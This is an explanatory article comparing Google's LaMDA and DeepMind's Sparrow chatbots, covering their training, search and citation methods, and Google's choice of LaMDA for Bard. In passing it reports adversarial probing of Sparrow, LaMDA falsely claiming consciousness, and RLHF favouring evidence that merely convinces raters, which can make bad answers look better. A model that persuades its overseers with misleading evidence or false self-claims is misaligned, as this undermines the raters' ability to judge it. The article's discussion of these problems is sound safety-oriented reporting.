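# LaMDA and Sparrow: two Google chatbot designs and the launch of Bard

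## Two chatbot projects inside Alphabet, 2020 to 2022

LaMDA and Sparrow are chatbots that two research groups inside Alphabet, Google's parent company, described in 2022 papers. LaMDA (Language Models for Dialog Applications) came from Google itself, and Sparrow came from DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Alphabet ran as a separate company. Both groups wanted a chatbot that avoids harmful answers and keeps to the facts, and both paid people to judge its answers. Google's researchers used the judgements to train classifiers that discarded unsafe answers and ranked the rest. DeepMind's researchers also ranked answers, but they used the judgements to define a reward as well and trained the chatbot itself to increase it, a technique known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

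OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Google answered in 2023 with Bard, which ran on a small version of LaMDA, although Alphabet already had Sparrow, a documented chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), states that LaMDA relies on supervised learning and ranking "rather than reinforcement learning". The history of the two systems up to November 2022 suggests that they mostly were not competing for the same job, which makes the choice less surprising.

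### How a chatbot learns from human judgements

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to eat cooked rice that has stood on the kitchen counter overnight. (It is not. Some bacterial spores survive boiling, and the toxin that the bacteria then produce survives reheating.)

Work on such a chatbot starts with pre-training. Developers feed a neural network a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The probability that the network assigns to a whole text is the product of those predictions:

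$$P(X)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})$$

This objective does not favour good advice. The training text includes both food-safety leaflets and forum posts by people who have eaten old rice for years and feel fine, and the network may answer like either. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) compared pre-trained models of 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters and found that the larger ones conversed better but were hardly any safer. They attributed this to the training text, which contains both safe and unsafe examples.

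Supervised fine-tuning is further training on chosen example answers. Someone writes or selects a good reply to the rice question ("No, throw it away, and next time put it in the fridge within an hour"), and the developers train the network to imitate that reply and thousands of others.

A discriminator is a classifier that predicts how raters, people paid or recruited to judge a chatbot's answers, would label an answer. For example, raters read "Go ahead, I do it all the time" and mark it unsafe. From many such labels, the discriminator learns to predict ratings for answers that nobody has rated. In LaMDA, the same network writes the answers and scores them. After it produces a reply, the software adds the name of an attribute, such as "unsafe", and reads the probability that the network assigns to each rating. This takes only a few extra tokens because the network has already processed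 the conversation and the reply. Thoppilan and colleagues also used these scores to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept the 800,000 that scored as safe and of good quality, and fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate them.

Reranking means generating several candidate answers and showing the user the one that scores best. For the rice question, LaMDA might produce a dozen replies. The software drops any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold and ranks the rest by quality, with sensibleness counting three times as much as specificity or interestingness. Reranking doesn't change the network, so LaMDA may generate the dangerous reply again the next time someone asks, and the filter has to catch it again.

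A reward model is also trained on human judgements, and developers use its score either to choose answers or to train another model. The line between a discriminator and a reward model is thin, and has more to do with use than with construction. Sparrow had two kinds. For the first, raters saw several replies to the same question and picked the best. The resulting Preference RM gives each reply a score $s$, such that the predicted chance of raters choosing reply $i$ is

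$$P(i)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If "throw it away" scores 2 and "go ahead" scores 0, the model predicts that raters will choose "throw it away" about 88% of the time. The other kind of reward model, the Rule RM, estimates the probability that a dialogue has broken a given written rule, such as one against medical advice.

RLHF takes the further step of changing the chatbot. It writes a reply about the rice, the reward models score it, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the chatbot $\pi$ that achieves

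$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{D},\ s\sim\pi}\left[R(s\mid c)\right]$$

where $c$ is a conversation so far, drawn from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, $s$ is the reply, and $R$ is the reward. After enough rounds the chatbot tends to give the good answer at the first attempt. Glaese and colleagues compared the costs: reranking is expensive every time somebody uses the chatbot, whereas RLHF is expensive once, during training, and adds nothing afterwards. Developers can combine the two, as DeepMind did. RLHF also has a failure of its own, since a chatbot that chases a score may collapse into repeating one high-scoring reply. DeepMind's team countered this with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with.

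All of these methods depend on raters who judge correctly. A rater who has never heard of the bacterium may well prefer the friendly reply that says the rice is fine, and the discriminator and reward model will then both reproduce the mistake. Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge AI output they could not reliably judge unaided. A simple method is to show the rater a passage from a food-safety page next to the reply about the rice. More ambitious proposals deal with questions that a reference passage can't settle. In debate, for example, AI systems point out flaws in each other's statements while a human judges.

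### Google's research teams and DeepMind

Google Brain was a deep-learning team within Google Research. DeepMind was not part of Google. VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* described it as a subsidiary of Alphabet, and SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind advances AI safety with new Sparrow chatbot* (2022) called it an Alphabet unit. Alphabet merged DeepMind with the Brain team in April 2023.

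Sparrow can be credited to DeepMind, since every author on its paper gave DeepMind as their affiliation. The phrase "Google Brain's LaMDA" is common but only partly documented. The LaMDA paper has sixty authors, and the only affiliation given is "Google". However, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) signed *LaMDA*, the research blog post that accompanied the paper, as "Google Research, Brain Team". Four of the eleven people who wrote the Brain team's earlier chatbot paper (Thoppilan, Hall, Kulshreshtha and Le) also co-wrote the LaMDA paper. LaMDA therefore grew out of Brain's work, but "Google's LaMDA" is the safer name because nothing in the byline assigns the other authors to Brain.

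Google and DeepMind both trained their large models on Google's TPU chips. Sparrow used Google Search to look things up, and DeepMind's researchers noted that their written rules resembled LaMDA's safety objectives. But the two organisations trained separate base models on different collections of text, with different software. They also asked their raters for different things. LaMDA's raters labelled answers one at a time, as safe or unsafe, sensible or not, and never chose between competing answers. Google would have had to collect such comparisons before it could train a preference model like Sparrow's.

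### From Meena to LaMDA

Google's line of chatbots began in January 2020 with Meena. Chatbots of the time often relied on hand-built parts, such as rules or dialogue managers. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked whether a single, sufficiently large network could do without them. They trained Meena, a network of 2.6 billion parameters, for 30 days on 40 billion words of public social media conversation.

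Raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of the two percentages is the sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA. Raters also judged specificity because vague replies can score well on sensibleness. A dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% on sensibleness but zero on specificity. In free conversation, the full version of Meena reached an SSA of 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize five times in a different version from the one tested.

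The more consequential finding was that versions of Meena with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, also had higher SSA. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. If better prediction alone made for better conversation, the obvious next step was to train a bigger network on more text. But the evidence came from versions of a single model, and Adiwardana and colleagues were unsure whether the trend would continue. They also never encouraged anyone to provoke the chatbot, so a high SSA was not evidence that it was safe.

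Meena also used an early form of reranking. It generated 20 candidate replies and kept the one it assigned the highest probability. LaMDA's designers kept this procedure but ranked the replies by predicted ratings instead of probability. Google withheld a public demonstration of Meena. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) gave safety and bias as the reason and named factuality as a subject for later work.

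Google announced LaMDA at its I/O developer conference on 18 May 2021. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google shows off advances in conversational AI, search and TPU chips* (2021), the company showed the chatbot holding one conversation as the dwarf planet Pluto and another as a paper aeroplane. The research paper followed in January 2022. The largest LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and was pre-trained on 1.56 trillion words, nearly forty times as many as Meena. The training data included both dialogue and ordinary web documents, so LaMDA could serve as a general language model before fine-tuning for conversation.

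By then Google's researchers knew that making a model larger improved quality and, to some extent, groundedness (among answers that make claims about the world, the share whose claims an authoritative source supports), but had little effect on safety. Training on data from raters improved all three, and this data amounted to less than 0.001% of the volume of the pre-training data. Thoppilan and colleagues called the result "just a recipe" for making LaMDAs that might eventually lead to production-ready versions for specific applications.

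### From Gopher to Sparrow

DeepMind's chatbot work began with Gopher, a general language model with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, December 2021) presented Gopher and tested it on 152 tasks. It beat the best existing language models on about 81% of the tasks with comparable results. The researchers turned Gopher into a chatbot without changing the network, by writing a prompt, a passage of text that precedes the conversation and steers the model. They also found that larger models were more likely to respond to toxic prompts with toxic text, but were better at recognising toxic text. This finding bears directly on the later work because it suggests that a model may be useful for evaluating text even if it is no safer at generating it.

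Gopher was also much larger than its training data justified. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion to make the best use of a given computing budget. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly one per parameter. The team then used the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about four times as much text, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, and stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget.

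Chinchilla needs far less computation than Gopher to fine-tune and to run, which was a practical advantage for a chatbot project because RLHF takes a lot of computation. Sparrow's training kept five models in memory at once, including the chatbot, the reward models and a frozen copy of the starting model. Glaese and colleagues managed this by having the five share most of their layers. A base model a quarter of Gopher's size must have made it much easier.

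DeepMind published Sparrow on 22 September 2022. GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system, backed its answers with quoted evidence, and Sparrow extended this practice to conversation. The researchers started with Chinchilla and a hand-written prompt. Raters chose the best of several replies, or received one rule and tried to make the chatbot break it, which is called adversarial probing. The researchers trained reward models on the results, used those models to improve the chatbot, and repeated the process with the improved version. The 23 rules included "Do not make statements which are threatening".

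After training, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) put the rate for the original prompted model at roughly three times that. The written rules contributed to this result. When the team rewarded Sparrow only for rater preference, raters liked its answers much more, but it broke more rules. RLHF trains a chatbot toward whatever the reward models measure, which does not necessarily make it safer.

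### What each project was for

LaMDA was designed for open-ended conversation. *LaMDA*, Google's announcement of the model, described a chatbot that could talk "in a free-flowing way about a seemingly endless number of topics", and mentioned new kinds of applications. The measures suited this purpose, since the researchers added to SSA a score for interestingness, which raters gave to replies likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity. The researchers also tried LaMDA as a music recommender and in the role of Mount Everest, answering questions about itself. Google wrote about building conversational abilities into more of its products.

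Glaese and colleagues designed Sparrow for a narrower task: information-seeking dialogue, in which a user wants answers to questions and follow-up questions. They preferred this to chit-chat because success is easier to judge and harms are easier to define.

The Sparrow team hypothesized that dialogue would eventually become a key part of supervising AI systems accurately, and they chose to work on it partly to build experience and infrastructure for that purpose. They illustrated the need with a discussion among several of the paper's authors about whether Sparrow had replied acceptably to a user who wanted help finding a boyfriend. One author objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A colleague pointed out that it had not, and the objector agreed. Another author then noticed a flaw that both had missed, in the way Sparrow spoke of its own gender. If the people who wrote the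 rules need several turns to judge a short chat, a lone rater with a harder case will need help, and a capable enough chatbot might provide it. The Sparrow team acknowledged that the evidence for such help was mixed at the time. In one experiment, model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, but in another, showing people explanations did not make them more accurate.

DeepMind presented Sparrow as a "research model and proof of concept", and ended its post by recruiting for its Scalable Alignment team. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind safety researcher who co-wrote the paper, told VentureBeat that the company had not deployed Sparrow because the chatbot had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Asked about commercial uses, he said, "We're not close to there."

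LaMDA, like Sparrow, involved safety research. Thoppilan and colleagues described their safety work as, at a high level, a process for aligning AI with human values, and Cheng and Thoppilan called it "very early work". As described in their papers, neither system was ready for the public, but Google's researchers had set out a method for building applications, while DeepMind's had built a system for studying supervision.

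On 30 November 2022, just under ten weeks after DeepMind's post about Sparrow, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, free of charge.

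## How each system looked up facts and cited sources

Filtering and reranking choose among answers the model has already written, so they don't help when every candidate contains the same false claim. Making the model larger helps only partly. Groundedness in the pre-trained LaMDA models rose from 45% at 2 billion parameters to 57.9% at 137 billion. Thoppilan and colleagues suggested this may be because larger models can memorise more uncommon facts. But memorised facts go out of date. For example, a model that learned the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age during training will get it wrong after his next birthday.

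Google and DeepMind both connected their chatbots to a search engine. LaMDA writes an answer and then looks up the claims in it, while Sparrow searches first and writes its answer with the search result as part of its input. The two companies also gave their raters different jobs, which matters more for oversight than the order of searching and writing.

### LaMDA's toolset and research loop

LaMDA's toolset consists of a search system, a calculator and a translator. The model sends a line of text to the toolset, which tries it on all three tools. Each tool returns a list of text results, or an empty list if it can't parse the input. The calculator turns "135+7721" into "7856", the translator turns "hello in French" into "Bonjour", and the search system answers a question about Nadal's age with "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". The search system can also return short passages from web pages and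 their URLs.

When a user writes a message, the network first drafts a reply without searching. It then reads the conversation and the draft, and generates a line that begins with a recipient's name. If the line begins with "TS", for toolset, the software sends the rest to the tools, adds the result to the network's input and runs the network again. If it begins with "User", the software shows the rest to the user and the loop ends. For example, if the draft gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the network might generate "TS, Rafael Nadal's age", receive the figure 35, and then generate "User, He is 35 years old right now".

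The network learned from examples when to search and what to search for. Google's researchers wrote no rules for either and only capped the number of queries so that the loop could not run forever.

The cap was four in the example that Thoppilan and colleagues walk through, in which one of them asked LaMDA what it thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. The draft praised her work and added that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. That plausible-sounding claim doesn't fit the dates. Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

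The network then searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" and received a passage from an Australian gallery's online catalogue about how late in life Gascoigne had come to art. Next it sent the same query again, because repeating a query brings up the next result in the ranking. The second passage, from the same page, mentioned that Gascoigne had practised ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement, before she took up sculpture. The network then told the user that her life was inspiring, mentioned the flower arrangement and gave the address of the page.

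The network replaced the false claim about Miró, for which it had found no support, with a claim that it had found support for. Neither passage mentions Miró, so the network had no source that contradicted the original claim. Users don't normally see the draft or the queries, so they would not know that the claim had been made. The reply also drifted from the question about the sculptures to the sculptor's life.

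Other systems of the time added search results to the conversation before the model wrote anything. LaMDA's research step instead worked on a finished draft, so Google's researchers could train for groundedness without losing their gains in safety and quality.

### How LaMDA learned to search

Google's researchers first observed that raters chatting with each other made well-supported claims more often when they could use the toolset. The researchers therefore decided to teach LaMDA to use it as these raters did.

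Some raters talked with LaMDA, and others read records of earlier conversations one turn at a time. For each of LaMDA's statements, the rater decided whether it contained a claim that might need a source. Common sense did not count, and neither did claims about the character LaMDA was improvising, such as "I baked three cakes last week." If nothing needed checking, the rater marked the statement as good. Otherwise the rater researched the claim through the same text interface that the model would later use, rewrote the statement to fit the results, and added the addresses of any web pages used.

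This produced 40,000 turns of conversation with recorded queries and rewritten answers. For a further 9,000 turns, raters labelled LaMDA's own queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect, which gave the researchers data for ranking candidates. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train LaMDA on the raters' work. They wrote that the raters corrected the model "in a way that LaMDA can learn to imitate".

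### How well LaMDA's answers held up

To measure groundedness, the researchers had LaMDA continue 784 turns of conversation from Wizard of Wikipedia, a published collection of dialogues on many topics. They asked three raters to judge each answer and check every factual claim in it using a search tool. Of the answers that made claims about the world, 73.2% passed.

Of the answers that made claims about the world, 65% gave the web addresses of their sources. This measure, called citation accuracy, excludes well-known facts, such as that horses have four legs. Despite its name, it does not show whether the linked page supports the answer.

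Learning to search accounts for only 5.3 points of the 73.2%. The largest network scored 57.9% before any fine-tuning, and training for quality and safety alone raised this to 67.9%. The search training had a larger effect on informativeness, the share of all answers that carry supported information about the world, which rose from 50.5% to 62.3%. The two measures differ only in their denominator, so dividing informativeness by the first measure gives the share of answers that made any factual claim, which was about 74% before the search training and 85% after it. Search training therefore mainly led LaMDA to make factual claims more often, while the proportion of those claims that were supported rose modestly. Part of the increase may also be an artefact, because raters had instructions to count any answer containing a web address as factual.

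LaMDA did no better when it played a role. In about 30% of its answers as Mount Everest, it stated facts that raters could not trace to any known source. Raters still found 65% of its answers in that role helpful, compared with 18% of answers from the network without fine-tuning.

LaMDA could give a wrong answer even when it linked to a source. One user asked how many apples would be left after giving away 18,371 out of 184,624. LaMDA answered 164,292 to one wording of the question and six to another, linking the second answer to a page on a homework-help site. The correct number is 166,253. The toolset's calculator could have found it if the network had sent it the subtraction, and LaMDA had just added two much larger numbers correctly. In another conversation, LaMDA correctly denied that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon and linked to a history site, but a few turns later it said he had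 brought back moon rock. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that their progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

### GopherCite, Sparrow's forerunner

DeepMind's Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, criticised LaMDA for "putting the burden of fact verification on the user" by showing only a web address. Their system, GopherCite, was a version of the 280-billion-parameter Gopher that answered single questions and backed each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page.

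GopherCite did not write its own search queries. The software forwarded the user's question to Google Search and gave the network long extracts from the results. The network then wrote an answer, followed by the title of a document and a quote from it. In probabilities, with $c$ standing for the retrieved documents:

$$P(\text{answer},\text{evidence}\mid\text{question},c)=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},c)\;P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{answer},\text{question},c)$$

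GopherCite's network produces the answer first and then a quote to go with it. While it is quoting, the software blocks any text that does not occur in the source document, so GopherCite cannot invent a quote. But because the answer comes first, the quote may not be the reason for it, and the researchers did not try to guarantee that it was.

Raters saw two answers to the same question, each with its quote. They judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable and relevant reply) and supported (the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true), then picked the answer they preferred. The researchers took training data only from raters whose preferences had closely matched their own in a trial. They trained a reward model on about 33,000 of these comparisons and used it for reranking and reinforcement learning. The reward model received the quote but not the rest of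 the document, so that its scores were based on the same information the raters had.

On 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into a search engine, the best version of GopherCite gave a supported and plausible answer 80% of the time. The collection's reference answers, paired with passages chosen by people, scored 83.5%. On 121 questions from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations, GopherCite gave such answers 67% of the time. Much of this performance came from reranking, in which a reward model chose the best of 64 answers. On the Natural Questions set, reranking raised the supervised version's score from 50% with its first answer to 80%.

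GopherCite also replied "I don't know" if the reward model scored its best answer below a chosen threshold. When it skipped the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of supported and plausible answers among the rest rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5.

Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Its answers were supported and plausible 59% of the time, but both truthful and informative only 22% of the time. The test exposed the main weakness of quoting, which is that a quote can support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

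The raters' comments suggest that they knew these answers weren't literally true, so better instructions might have prevented some of the errors. The researchers also saw a deeper problem. If no web page says that Red Bull can't make wings grow, a system that must always quote a source is more likely to give the false answer, because it has no quote to support the true one.

### How Sparrow searched and showed its evidence

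Sparrow brought this approach into conversation, where a user's message may not work as a search query on its own. For example, a user asking about the astronauts on the International Space Station may follow up with "What do they do up there?" Sparrow writes its own query from the conversation so far. The software sends the query to Google Search, extracts the text of the pages it finds, and cuts out a fragment of up to 500 characters around Google's snippet. Sparrow uses one such fragment as part of its input when it writes its reply, and raters see the same fragment next to the reply.

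The fragments are short because Sparrow could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the prompt, the conversation and the evidence. GopherCite could pick its quote from a much longer extract, but DeepMind's researchers dropped that feature in Sparrow for lack of room.

For each turn, Sparrow generates eight candidate replies. It writes four without searching. For the other four, it writes two search queries, retrieves two text fragments for each, and writes one reply from each fragment. The reward models score all eight replies, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This ranking therefore also determines whether the reply cites evidence. A reply with a clear source should rank highest when the user asks for the radius of the Earth, while "How are you?" should get a reply without evidence.

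The Preference RM learned this mostly from comparisons between four replies, two with evidence and two without. Before seeing the replies, raters said whether the chatbot should search. They then judged whether each reply was plausible and whether its evidence supported it. If a reply had no evidence, they judged whether a quote from the internet could have supported it. Finally, they chose the best reply. Glaese and colleagues also reused more than 23,000 comparisons from GopherCite.

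When Sparrow answered a factual question with evidence, raters found the reply supported and plausible 78% of the time. The original prompted model, made to search on every turn, reached 61%. A version with supervised fine-tuning and the same reranking, but no reinforcement learning, reached 76%, and the two-point difference is too small to attribute to reinforcement learning.

Sparrow also agreed with raters more than 90% of the time about whether a turn needed evidence. In 7% of cases, raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, but in about half of those cases they changed their minds after reading the reply. Some of the remaining cases were medical questions that Sparrow rightly declined to answer.

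The 78% figure leaves out factual questions that Sparrow answered without evidence. Sparrow supplied evidence on 84% of the turns where raters thought it necessary. Multiplying the two figures suggests that Sparrow gave a plausible reply with convincing evidence on about two thirds of these turns.

DeepMind also compared Sparrow with GopherCite on GopherCite's ELI5 questions. For this test Sparrow had to search every time and chose among four candidate answers, while GopherCite chose among sixteen. Raters judged 54% of Sparrow's answers and 59% of GopherCite's to be supported and plausible, but each figure had a margin of error of more than seven points either way, so the test did not show which system was better. GopherCite had scored 67% on the same questions in its own paper, which shows how much such figures can vary between rounds of rating. When raters compared the two systems' answers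 side by side, they preferred Sparrow's in 63% of cases. This was a good result for a model a quarter of GopherCite's size that could also handle follow-up questions, though raters' preferences do not measure accuracy.

Glaese and colleagues made a separate, small check of correctness. They collected 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted model without search, in which raters asked factual questions of their own choosing. Several of the researchers fact-checked the replies against outside sources, ignoring the evidence that Sparrow had shown. They judged around 80% of Sparrow's answers to be true or mostly true. This is the most direct evidence of Sparrow's accuracy in conversation, but it is weak because the researchers were grading their own system and nobody had tried to make it give wrong answers. They wrote that finding cases where Sparrow was wrong was "not challenging".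 Results on TriviaQA, a quiz-type benchmark, give some independent support, since search evidence improved accuracy in every category of question they examined.

### Why 73.2% and 78% measure different things

It is tempting to set LaMDA's 73.2% beside Sparrow's 78% and conclude that Sparrow was slightly more factual. The two figures answer different questions.

| | LaMDA: groundedness | Sparrow: supported and plausible |
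|---|---|---|
| Score | 73.2% | 78% |
| Answers counted | All answers that make claims about the world, with or without a link | Answers to factual questions that came with evidence |
| Who finds the source | The rater, with a search tool | Sparrow, which displays a fragment |
| What the rater judges | Whether reliable sources confirm every claim | Whether the answer is reasonable and the fragment backs it up |
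| Test material | Turns from Wizard of Wikipedia | Questions from ELI5 and from raters asked to put factual questions |

When someone asked LaMDA who wrote *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, it replied "Douglas Adams?" with no link. A rater can confirm this in seconds, so it would count towards groundedness, but Sparrow's measure would leave it out because there is no evidence to assess. Conversely, raters accepted the Red Bull answer as supported and plausible because the displayed quote contained the word "wings", but a rater following LaMDA's instructions to check whether the claim is factually correct ought to reject it.

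LaMDA's measure comes closer to testing accuracy, although it relies on raters to search well. Sparrow's measure tests whether the evidence supports the answer. Neither team ran the two systems on the same questions, so the published results don't establish which was more accurate.

### Evidence as help for raters

LaMDA's raters did the research themselves. A rater checking the claim about Gascoigne and Miró had to decide what to search for, read the results, notice that the dates didn't fit and write a better sentence. The model then learned to copy this work. The check was independent of the model because raters could find sources that contradicted its answer. But it was slow, and LaMDA's training didn't make later claims easier for raters to check. When raters couldn't find or understand the relevant source, the model had no good research to imitate.

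Sparrow's raters judged a reply by comparing it with a short passage of evidence. Glaese and colleagues wanted them to be able to do this without research of their own. The reward models learned from those judgements to favour replies with clear evidence, so better training should also make Sparrow easier to judge. This is a modest form of scalable oversight, meant to let a rater who has never heard of Gascoigne catch a false claim about her.

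It is uncertain how much seeing evidence helped raters, since the Sparrow team did not compare the accuracy of raters who saw it with that of raters who didn't. The team reported that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether a statement was faithful to its source. They also cited psychological research showing that people may hold on to strong beliefs despite good evidence against them.

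Sparrow's evidence also helped with only a narrow range of claims, because Sparrow used one fragment at a time. Menick and colleagues gave the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. This is true, but unless a page states it directly, supporting it would take a list of every president's occupations. Other claims depend on weighing several studies against each other. LaMDA had an advantage here because its research loop could collect several results before it answered.

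DeepMind's researchers also didn't check the quality of Sparrow's sources. They excluded Reddit from its search results only because some of their test questions came from there, and they left other forums in. Sparrow often found convincing pages to support medical or financial answers, and even stereotypes. The researchers suspected that this was one reason their training failed to reduce violations of some rules, including those against medical advice and stereotyping. The evidence may have made bad answers look better to the rater.

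The most serious problem is that the system being judged also supplies the evidence. Raters mark an answer as supported when the quoted fragment convinces them, and both reranking and reinforcement learning then favour whatever convinces raters. That will usually be good evidence, but it could also be a quote from a single striking study, if the rater doesn't know that other researchers failed to replicate it. LaMDA's raters searched independently, so they would at least have a chance of finding the failed replications.

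Menick and colleagues proposed to deal with this through debate, in which a second AI system would look for quotes that count against the answer. Geoffrey Irving, who had helped develop the idea of debate in 2018, co-wrote both the GopherCite and Sparrow papers. But neither system included such an opponent, and raters saw only the evidence that came with the answer.

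## Why Google chose LaMDA for Bard

In February 2023 Google explained why Bard would start on a small version of LaMDA, but nobody involved in the decision seems to have said publicly why Google preferred LaMDA to Sparrow. The most likely explanation is that Google already owned LaMDA, had begun testing it with the public, and wanted a product quickly once ChatGPT was out. Sparrow belonged to a separate company whose researchers called it a proof of concept. This explanation is an inference from one announcement by Google, a handful of interviews with named people, and press reports that often rely on unnamed employees.

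### Why Google held LaMDA back

Google had kept its chatbots from the public since it withheld Meena in 2020. MIT Technology Review wrote that this was probably wise, recalling Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was posting racist and misogynistic abuse within hours of its release on Twitter in 2016.

Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, said in Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that the main obstacles to releasing the chatbot were worries about public relations and the memory of Tay. Business Insider (2023) reported a similar account from Noam Shazeer, an engineer who worked on LaMDA. He blamed "large companies having concerns about launching projects that can say anything", and said these companies weighed what they might lose against what they might gain.

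The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account from former colleagues of Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who created Meena. Fox Business carried the story as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which says the two men began pressing Google to release the chatbot more than two years before the report and resigned after managers stalled. According to Business Insider's summary, executives objected that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for AI safety and fairness. They blocked attempts to send it to outside researchers, add it to Google Assistant and offer the public a demo.

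The same reporting suggested a commercial motive. According to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, the executives also feared for a search advertising business worth more than $200 billion. The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor* explained this fear with the "innovator's dilemma", Clayton Christensen's 1997 term for the difficulty established companies have adopting technology that undercuts their existing business. Google earns money from its search results pages. If a chatbot drew people away from those pages and earned less per question, Google would earn less overall, even if the chatbot made a profit.

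The argument is plausible, but no named participant has confirmed it. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Alphabet's DeepMind, rejected it in Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*. He said that Google had waited in order to be "responsible", and that fear had nothing to do with it. His position would have made it hard for him to say anything else.

These motives help to explain why Google released no chatbot before ChatGPT, but not why it then chose LaMDA, because a Sparrow that said something offensive or drew people away from search would have done Google the same damage. LaMDA had already embarrassed the company. In 2022 Google fired an engineer who had published a conversation in which LaMDA falsely claimed to have human-like consciousness. Fortune (2023) recalled the episode five days before Google announced Bard. DeepMind's rules for Sparrow included one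 against claiming to be a person, so if Google had cared only about avoiding another such story, Sparrow might have looked like the better choice.

Google slightly relaxed its policy before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2022 it opened registration for AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying experimental AI systems, and admitted small groups of users in the United States first. The app offered three narrow demos, in which LaMDA described an imaginary place, broke a goal down into smaller tasks, or talked about dogs and tried to return to the subject if the user wandered off. Users could not ask LaMDA whatever they liked, but the trial gave Google some experience of offering it to the public. DeepMind is not known to have run a similar trial of Sparrow.

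### From ChatGPT to Bard

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 reportedly led Google to declare a "code red", because a chatbot that answered questions threatened its dominance in search. In January 2023, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) described both events as pressure on Google to move fast.

Google's leaders sounded calmer when they spoke to staff in December. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that employees at a company-wide meeting asked whether Google was losing its lead to less cautious rivals. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Jeff Dean, head of Google's AI division, replied that releasing models too quickly could damage Google's reputation, whereas smaller start-ups had little to lose. Google may have been preparing a chatbot by then, but these reports don't show when its leaders decided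 to launch one.

In January 2023 attention turned to Sparrow. Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, a profile of Hassabis dated 12 January, quoted him as saying, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He also told the magazine that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow, a trial with a limited group of users, that year. The Independent was among the outlets that reported the plan, in *DeepMind's AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims*. DeepMind was holding Sparrow back to work on features that ChatGPT lacked and that depended on reinforcement learning, such as citing sources. Hassabis thought it right to be cautious about these features.

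The Sparrow described in September 2022 already cited sources, so Hassabis presumably meant that its citations were not yet good enough for the public. That version still fairly often cited passages that didn't support its answers, which leaves users who trust the citations worse off.

It is also unclear when Hassabis made this remark. When Time interviewed him again later in 2023, the interviewer said they had last spoken in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out. If Hassabis mentioned the private beta then, DeepMind was already considering releasing Sparrow before it had to compete with ChatGPT. But Time may have contacted him or DeepMind again before publishing the profile, since the profile compared the two chatbots.

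Some journalists took the remark as a hint about Google's plans. The Decoder suggested that Google could launch a commercial chatbot through DeepMind to compete with both Google Search and OpenAI. That way, Google could reassure shareholders and still respond quickly if people began to use chatbots for search. The Decoder also saw good reason to believe that Sparrow would perform at least as well as ChatGPT. It based this on the results of Chinchilla, Sparrow's underlying model, but nobody had published a direct comparison of the two chatbots.

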